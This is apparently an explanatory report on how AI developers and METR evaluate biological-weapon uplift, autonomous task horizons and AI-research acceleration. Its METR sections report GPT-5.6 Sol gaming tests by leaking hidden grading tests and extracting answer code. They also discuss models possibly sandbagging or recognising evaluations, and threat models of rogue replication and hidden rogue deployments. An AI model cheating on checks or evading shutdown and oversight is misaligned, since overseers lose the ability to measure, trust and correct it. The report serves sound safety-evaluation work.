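| OpenAI | 108 open-ended questions on faulty laboratory instructions | Median expert: 42%; experts' consensus: 54% | ChatGPT agent below both |
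| OpenAI | Questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | Expert at the 80th percentile: 63%; experts' consensus: 80% | ChatGPT agent between the two |

Multiple-choice questions measure whether a model knows facts and can recognise a correct answer. Few of them still separate strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores on most of the public biology tests. Tests this easy for current models can no longer rule out dangerous abilities.

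Troubleshooting questions, in which the model reads about a failed experiment and has to find the mistake, are closer to the help a novice would want. But an expert wrote the description, using the right vocabulary and including the details that matter. A beginner may not know which details matter, or may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

In the long virology tasks, the model works as an agent, using search and specialist software to complete a chain of design steps. Unlike quizzes, these tasks test whether the model can keep a complicated piece of work on track, but they still take place entirely on a computer.

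The developers also asked specialists to question the models at length. Seven experts spent three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that did not refuse requests, and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to be most helpful to graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields. It still made errors that could set a partly experienced person back by months. Deloitte, the consulting firm that tested Opus 4 for Anthropic, found that the model posed more risk at certain stages than earlier models did, but also made mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

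Tests of ChatGPT agent by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, show how easily a test can miss an ability. SecureBio gave the agent ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, most of which OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3. During two other SecureBio tests, however, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long searches. It answered after about 15 seconds of reasoning and scored below o3.

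None of this involved handling a living sample, obtaining materials or repeating a procedure until it worked. Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how much such hands-on skill matters. Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed thought the skill was important, though some suspected that people overstate how much of a barrier it is.

### Planning with and without the model

A trial comparing people with and without the model is a more direct measure of uplift, the benefit the model gives them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven leading developers in July of that year and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

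In the trial Anthropic reported for Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42% and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

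The ratio for Opus 4 was 2.53, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3. In effect, it applied a safety buffer whose width it had not announced beforehand.

Even a perfect plan could not have reached the upper level with this control group. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of five times, or a raw gain of 0.8, would add significant risk. The control group averaged 25%, so meeting those conditions would have taken a score of 125% or 105%, and the highest possible ratio was 4. The ratio also depends on how generously the graders mark weak plans, because a harsher scheme lowers the control score and raises the ratio. With groups this small, the control average is also uncertain, and Anthropic gave it as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure were 12%, the ratio for Opus 4 would be above 5, and if it were 38%,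 the ratio would be about 1.7.

A study from the UK's AI Security Institute had a similar result to Anthropic's. CSIS reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. A 4.7-fold increase in odds is a smaller increase in probability. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the figure for the model group would be about 34%, which is still a large effect. But both studies graded documents, and a novice with a feasible plan might still be unable to carry it out.

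### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices do laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

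The five tasks simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers registered their main measure, completion of the three core tasks, before the work began.

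Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at keeping cells alive in culture, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. They also did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

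So few people finished that the main comparison was not very informative. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how low the completion rates were. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%.

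These effects are far smaller than people would have expected from the written tests. The researchers had picked the models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks and 12% of the others. The participants' conversations with the models help explain the gap. The models gave usable step-by-step advice on growing cells, but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and novices could not tell good advice from bad. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual technique better than text does.

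Another possible explanation is that the participants did not know how to use the models well. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. If so, elicitation in the trial was weak, and novices with more practice at using the models might have gained more. The evidence is mixed, since heavy users did no better at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check.

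The trial also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. That is a miss rate of 64%, higher than any in the earlier table of tolerable rates. The trial would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

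The upper end of the interval, 2.62, also doesn't establish whether an effect would be material, because it describes a single task and a real project has many. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of five steps, the chance of completing all five would be about 5.4 times as high. The statistical model's estimate for the core sequence is only 1.32, which shows no such build-up, but only nine people in the whole trial completed that sequence. How much a given multiplier matters also depends on how many people try and how bad the result would be if one succeeded.

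Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder than their tasks. They also forbade study outside the sessions, and their participants worked alone with general-purpose chatbots, not with biology software built on them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, helped fund the trial and sat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. The trial is the best evidence so far against inferring danger directly from a model's scores on written tests, but it covered only novices and models from mid-2025.

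### Scores that did not explain the verdicts

Outside critics argued that the companies rarely explained in their 2025 reports why the published scores supported a verdict of "below the threshold", or what scores would have changed it. Epoch AI asked whether Anthropic's tests justified the opposite decision, to activate ASL-3.

Anthropic concluded, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4 was below ASL-3, even though several tests meant to rule out dangerous abilities had not done so. The model scored above 50% on both long virology tasks, where Anthropic needed a score below 50% to rule out concern. It too beat the expert average on the virology questions with images. It did meet the standard on the 33 weapons questions, but that standard is hard to interpret. Setting ties aside, a model exactly as knowledgeable as the experts would beat them on about half of the questions, and Sonnet 4 beat them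 on 17 of 33. By Anthropic's criterion this was "well below the threshold of concern", although the threshold is about helping novices. Anthropic seems to have relied mainly on Deloitte's expert judgement and on the planning trial, in which the volunteers used an early and probably weaker version of the model.

OpenAI's report has the same problem. All the models it compared beat the average human at virology troubleshooting and the 80th-percentile expert on hard-to-find know-how, but fell short of the experts on open-ended questions about faulty instructions. ChatGPT agent improved on its predecessors in some tests but not in others. OpenAI published human baselines for these tests but no score that would place a model in the High class. ChatGPT agent's results resemble o3's, yet only ChatGPT agent is classed as High, and readers can't work out from the report where the boundary lies.

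The system cards partly answer this objection. Anthropic wrote that some thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish and that it gave its complete assessment to outside testing partners. It also admitted that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. Secrecy is a fair reason to withhold the content of questions about weapons, but a weaker reason to withhold which tests decided the matter, because that information would be of little use to an attacker.

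The laboratory trial gives the companies' verdicts some support, since it suggests that a model could beat experts on written tests and still give a novice little help. But the companies did not have this result in the spring of 2025, and even if their verdicts turn out to be roughly right, the criticism that nobody outside could check them still applies.

### Known and novel weapons: CB-1 and CB-2

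In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy moved away from ruling thresholds in or out and towards overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, from a set of published notes on the company's documents. There are now two levels for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, from the same notes, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This is close to the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

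The wording of CB-2 has changed since then. The policy first described help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 requires that a model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, as ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an "updated threshold" for novel weapons among the changes to its policy. A model that made an expert team much faster but could not replace the team's best scientist might have met the earlier wording but would not meet the later one.

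Anthropic no longer tries to rule out CB-1 for its strongest models. It says it thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed that line, and it has since treated new models, including the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having crossed it. Safety then depends on safeguards that work and stay switched on. Anthropic introduced its biology filters in May 2025, but for the first eleven months they did not run on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Filters can also be too strict and block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still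 barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

Anthropic now has to judge whether it can rule out CB-2 capabilities. In June 2026 it placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, based on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5's test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and it shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 out of the higher class. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biology safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

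Anthropic had reasoned in a similar way about Claude Opus 5 in July. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model looked slightly better than Mythos 5 at virology, and that the weaknesses Anthropic cited were unproductive checking of its own work and a tendency to over-engineer. These weaknesses are evidence because a team without an expert would struggle to notice and correct them. But better prompts, better software or a little more training might remove them, so a verdict that depends on them may not last long.

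A relative assessment like this one can carry over any error in the earlier assessment. If Mythos 5.1 was closer to CB-2 than Anthropic believed, Opus 5.5 is too. A series of modest differences can also add up, which was OpenAI's reason for reclassifying ChatGPT agent. In the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic likewise declined to rely on one biology test because gradual gains could have a "frog-boiling effect" and hide the crossing of a threshold. A fixed reference point, such as a repeated trial with human experts, would show the total change across models.

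## Long autonomous tasks: METR's time horizon from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Software engineering has a fixed reference point of this kind, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, uses it to compare models released years apart. METR worries that AI able to work for long stretches without supervision might take over AI research, or escape its developer's control and keep itself running. Letting a model try either of these would be unsafe, so METR measures how long a task the model can complete and uses the result to argue what the model could not do.

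### From human working time to a score

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that METR updates with new measurements, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the expert.

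METR first pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, with roughly the same instructions and tools that the model will have. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. These people are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer and probably less for someone who knows the code.

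METR then connects the model to a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small group of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger group. Reviewers check the runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. If t is the length of a task and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

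p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, six times each. It succeeds in 57 of 60 runs on 15-minute tasks, 48 on one-hour tasks, 30 on four-hour tasks and 12 on 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and b = 1 fits these results almost exactly, giving a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Real curves can be flatter, which widens the gap between the two horizons. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

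The success rate that matters depends on the threat. An AI system that has to survive for weeks without a serious mistake needs high reliability, so its 50% horizon overstates the danger. A criminal who can start again after every failure can use a much less reliable model. If the invented curve held for longer tasks, the model would succeed at a 76-hour task once in 20 attempts.

The 95% interval comes from repeatedly drawing a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with some tasks appearing more than once and others not at all, and refitting the curve each time. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Its width depends mainly on the number of tasks, because repeated runs on the same task tend to agree. For example, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every run and another third on none. *How to game the METR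 plot*, a forum post about an earlier version of the suite, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

### The case METR made for GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises METR's argument. METR considered three dangers. The model might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. It might mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work. Or it might carry out what METR calls rogue replication, obtaining the resources it needs to run independently of people and keeping them when someone tries to shut it down. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be capable of any of these, and that the same was probably true of any model that improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 improved on OpenAI's o3.

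GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. o3's was 1 hour 30 minutes, and the increase was in line with the trend of earlier years.

How long a horizon would be dangerous is a matter of judgement. In November 2025, METR applied the same argument to a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and judged that even a 50% horizon of 20 hours would be too short for a tenfold speed-up or rogue replication. The dangerous level could be anywhere above 20 hours.

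For AI research, METR's reason is that people have to read, correct and understand what a model writes. In at least some areas, this takes more than a tenth of the time they would need to write the code themselves, so a tenfold speed-up requires a model that works almost without oversight. For rogue replication, a model would have to operate reliably while police and fraud investigators were looking for it. METR also found that models do worse in ordinary work than on its tasks. In a randomised trial described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them faster. This result supports METR's conclusion, but the gap between tests and ordinary work could shrink as people learn to use the tools.

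A low score may also reflect weak elicitation. METR identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 never solved and was confident that these were real failures, not faults in the tests. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, describes more of these checks.

| Possible reason for a low score | What METR tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a computing budget | Up to 32 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt | Only modest gains beyond 5 million |
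| A poor scaffold | Two alternatives, including OpenAI's own Codex | Both apparently did worse |
| Faulty tasks | Removed seven | Horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Harsh treatment of cheating | Counted 14 cheating runs as successes | Horizon rose to about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Deliberate underperformance | Examined the written reasoning from 81 runs | No sign of it |

When METR removed the seven tasks and also counted the cheating runs as successes, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, and the upper end of the interval rose to 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning, but the upper end is not far below 20 hours, which leaves little room for a more capable successor to stay under that level.

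The check for deliberate underperformance was the weakest. An automated monitor reviewed 789 of GPT-5's runs and found no clear evidence of it, but GPT-5 sometimes identified its situation as a test, and once named the exact test environment. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation, but thought that doing so undetected was well beyond models at the time and would have required an unlikely jump in ability.

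To find out whether there had been such a jump, METR had to ask OpenAI. It sent the company a list of assumptions, and OpenAI answered that:

- nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities;
- training had not directly pushed the model to hide its reasoning;
- the results fitted the increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms;
- OpenAI had no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results and knew of no prompting method or internal tool that would improve them drastically.

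METR asked for similar assurances about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and wrote that it had not independently verified them.

The argument therefore depends on three things. The score shows that GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3 at well-defined software tasks. METR's experience of how models perform in real work connects that score to the dangers. OpenAI's own statement is the main assurance that it had no tool like Naptime, which greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on software flaws. An outside tester can try more scaffolds but cannot show that the developer lacks a better one.

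Like any test just before release, the evaluation also came late. METR noted that if it had found GPT-5 dangerous, the best time to act would already have passed, so in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it tried to also cover the next six months of development. It projected the fastest plausible growth in the horizons of OpenAI's models and allowed for the company having an unreleased model about 60 days ahead. This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR rounded up to 20 hours. The projection assumed no breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power.

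### When the hard tasks run out

A developer can conclude that a model is below a dangerous level only if the upper end of the interval around its estimated time horizon is below that level. An estimate of 12 hours does not rule out a horizon of 50 hours if the interval extends to 66. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR can put upper and lower bounds on a model's ability only if its task suite contains both tasks the model solves and tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

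The table gives METR's estimates for five models. METR moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, so the first three estimates are not exactly comparable with the last two.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 15 min | 65 min to 4 h 30 min | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 75 min to 5 h 50 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 4.2 |
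| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5 h to 66 h | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 3.4 or less |

In every row, the lower end is within a factor of three of the estimate, but the upper end is much further from it for the two Opus models.

Another invented example shows why. Suppose a stronger model succeeds in 59 of 60 runs on 15-minute tasks, 56 of 60 on one-hour tasks and 48 of 60 on four-hour tasks. The suite has only two 16-hour tasks, and the model always solves one and always fails the other. The fitted horizon is between 16 and 17 hours. When resampling draws the failed task twice, the horizon falls only to about 7 hours, because the many successes on four-hour tasks keep the estimate from falling further. When it draws the solved task twice, the horizon rises to about 200 hours, because the sample has no failures on 16-hour tasks to limit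 the estimate.

METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave only a lower bound for its time horizon. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite, in which only 5 of 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If those five are a random sample of long tasks, and each is either solved or failed, a model with a true success rate of 50% would fail all five about 3% of the time. Five failures would therefore rule out a 50% success rate at 95% confidence. If the model solved one of the five, the result would no longer rule out that rate, because a model with a true rate of 50% would solve one or none about 19% of the time. Reaching the same confidence with one success would take eight tasks.

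METR had anticipated the limit in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it considered a composite model that matched the best real model's performance on each task. This composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or about 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks. Mythos Preview reached that range four months later. Its horizon was also already above the 13 hours 25 minutes that METR had projected as the worst case for OpenAI's models by April, though the projection did not cover Anthropic's models.

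The lengths of the hardest tasks are uncertain. When METR (2026) announced the current suite, it noted that 31 tasks take people eight hours or more, but that it had measured human times for only five of them. The other lengths are estimates. If those estimates were all double the true times, a model's apparent horizon on those tasks would also be about double its true value.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

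Cheating was another problem in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

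| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The interval excludes almost nothing, since its upper end of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

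The invented model with two 16-hour tasks shows how the scores can vary so widely. Suppose it succeeded by cheating in every run on both tasks. Counting those runs as failures gives a horizon of about 7 hours, and counting them as successes gives about 200. Discarding them gives about 17 hours, but that figure depends entirely on tasks of four hours or less. Discarding GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs likewise left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

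Earlier models had cheated too, but with less effect on their time horizons. METR marked about 4% of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs on its two harder groups of tasks as cheating, which changed the model's horizon by a factor of 1.4, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of the three rules is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that under this rule GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and behind Mythos Preview. Counting cheating as success gives a high figure that credits the model with work it never did, but someone who wants to rule out danger has to take that figure seriously, partly because breaking into a test's hidden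 files is itself a worrying skill. METR could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again, and it believes the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat.

The problem affected more than one model. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On tasks that take people longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The true share could be higher, since reviewers can only count the cheating they notice. These long tasks also determine the upper end of the interval.

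### What METR relied on instead

METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR cited the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, instead of the time horizon. Both suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks.

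This argument was weaker than the one for GPT-5, whose score METR had used to check whether the model was on trend. METR could not trust GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so it relied on the trend instead, which would have made a sudden jump in ability harder to notice. The benchmark scores could have revealed a jump, but they came from OpenAI, whose model was being assessed. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

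For the Frontier Risk Report, METR used a wider range of evidence, combining six benchmarks with eight open-ended challenges, information from the companies about their internal AI use, and a search for weaknesses in their monitoring (*Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR had previously argued only that the models were incapable, but this conclusion also depended on the companies' ability to investigate and respond. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

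METR has also tried measuring how much a model improves a result rather than whether it passes a task, so the measure still works for models that would pass every task in a pass-or-fail test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300. These figures are very uncertain because the estimate of what human improvements cost rests largely on interviews with two contributors. METR (2026) reports that a budget version of the speedrun was one of the five tasks it used to test Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

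On 20 November 2026, METR published new results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are better evidence of a real limit than failures on programming puzzles alone, because AI research also requires judgement. But they depend on human graders, who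 are slower than automatic tests and may disagree.

Adding longer tasks would let the suite measure longer time horizons, but timing people on them is expensive. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for the speedrun, one person's attempt at a 200-hour task costs $30,000 and takes five weeks. Timing three people on each of 20 such tasks would cost $1.8 million. If horizons keep doubling every four months, raising the suite's upper limit from 16 hours to 200 would keep it useful for about 15 more months.

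## AI that speeds up AI research: the evidence on Claude in 2026

A model can speed up AI research without working alone for weeks. It can write a researcher's code, run her experiments and find her mistakes while she decides what to try next. If a whole company works this way, it may finish its next model sooner, and that model may speed up the work further. METR fears that this process could make extreme abilities appear suddenly, before anyone is ready for them. Faster progress also makes other test results go out of date sooner. If a developer trusts a test result on biological weapons for six months because models improve only so much in that time, the same result would hold for only three months if progress were twice as fast.

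METR examined Anthropic's evidence about this danger twice in 2026, first in a short review and then in a much deeper investigation. Anthropic had reworded its threshold shortly before the review began.

### From a junior researcher's job to the pace of research

Before version 3.0, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two capability thresholds for AI research. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported in 2025 that the company would add protections if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or make scaling, which the policy measured in effective compute, accelerate too quickly.

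The condition about the entry-level researcher describes a job, so testers could in principle test it by giving the model the job. The word "fully" makes the condition hard to meet. A model that did 95% of a junior researcher's work but could not tell when an experiment had gone wrong would still be below the threshold. Automated tests cover only the parts of the job that a computer can score, so they can show that a model is below the threshold but not that it has reached it.

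The threshold in version 3.0, from February 2026, covers whole fields of research instead of one job. A model reaches it if the model could fully automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields. Anthropic uses AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understands that field best. It compares any acceleration with a doubling of research speed. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

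Testing a model on its own cannot show whether it speeds up research this much, because the effect also depends on how many people use the model, how much computing power they have for experiments and what else slows them down. The developer has to measure its pace of progress over many months, which it can do from company records. It then has to estimate what the pace would have been without AI, because nobody can observe that directly.

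This evidence also comes late, because a company can confirm a doubling only after progress has stayed at the new pace long enough to distinguish it from a lucky few months. A test of a junior researcher's tasks could give a warning before the model had sped up research. But the acceleration condition covers a danger that the job condition misses. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people choose the direction of the research. Human researchers would still be needed, but progress could be far faster.

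### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and judged it to be below the threshold. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the questions, which Anthropic shared with METR privately. The most important was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven people chose the most sceptical answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on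 reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

Anthropic had asked about the old threshold in its survey, whose title referred to ASL-4, the safety level attached to that threshold. In its February risk report, the first under the new policy, the company used the answers to argue about whole fields of research. This argument relies on precursor reasoning. A model that cannot do a junior researcher's job cannot do everyone's job, so it cannot fully automate AI research. If AI research is also the first field that AI would automate, the model cannot automate any other field either.

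METR accepted that AI research would probably come first, but wanted Anthropic to support this with evidence, such as comparisons of AI with human experts in several fields. It also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a large acceleration. The survey therefore addressed at most half of the new threshold.

METR thought the survey was weak evidence even for that half. Respondents who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer, "unlikely", as those who put it at 1%, so a unanimous "unlikely" doesn't show that the risk is very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage.

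The wording may also have pushed people towards reassuring answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out, and the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also held follow-up conversations only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk. This can remove false alarms but cannot find a danger that the other eleven people overlooked. METR considered both the wording and the follow-up smaller problems. It saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

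One of the five never said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but it had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer. METR raised the error before publication and expected Anthropic to correct it, so it published two versions of its review, one of the original report and one that allowed for the correction. Even with the correction, 15 answers is a small sample. If the 15 were chosen at random from Anthropic's researchers, their unanimity would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 18% of all the researchers putting the chance at 50% or more.

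In its 8 May summary, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could not automate research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating any important field. Anthropic had also shared examples of the model's mistakes and results from a benchmark index, which METR found useful but not sufficient. The conclusion was therefore probably correct, although Anthropic's published argument did not establish it.

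Anthropic did not yet have the months of public experience when it decided to release the model. A company that keeps a model for its own researchers will never have such experience. METR's tests also become less informative as models improve, because its time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours. A stronger internal model could pass the same kind of survey, and outsiders would have much less independent evidence to check the result.

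### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

METR distrusted the survey partly because of its own 2025 randomised trial, where it reported that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. The 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had made them 20% faster.

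In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it and felt as if it had taken 80. The programmers' estimate was wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported doubling of speed would really be an increase of about a third. The error could be different for other people and newer tools, but the trial shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. They rarely do the same task twice, so they have to compare the time they spent with a guess at how long it would have taken without AI.

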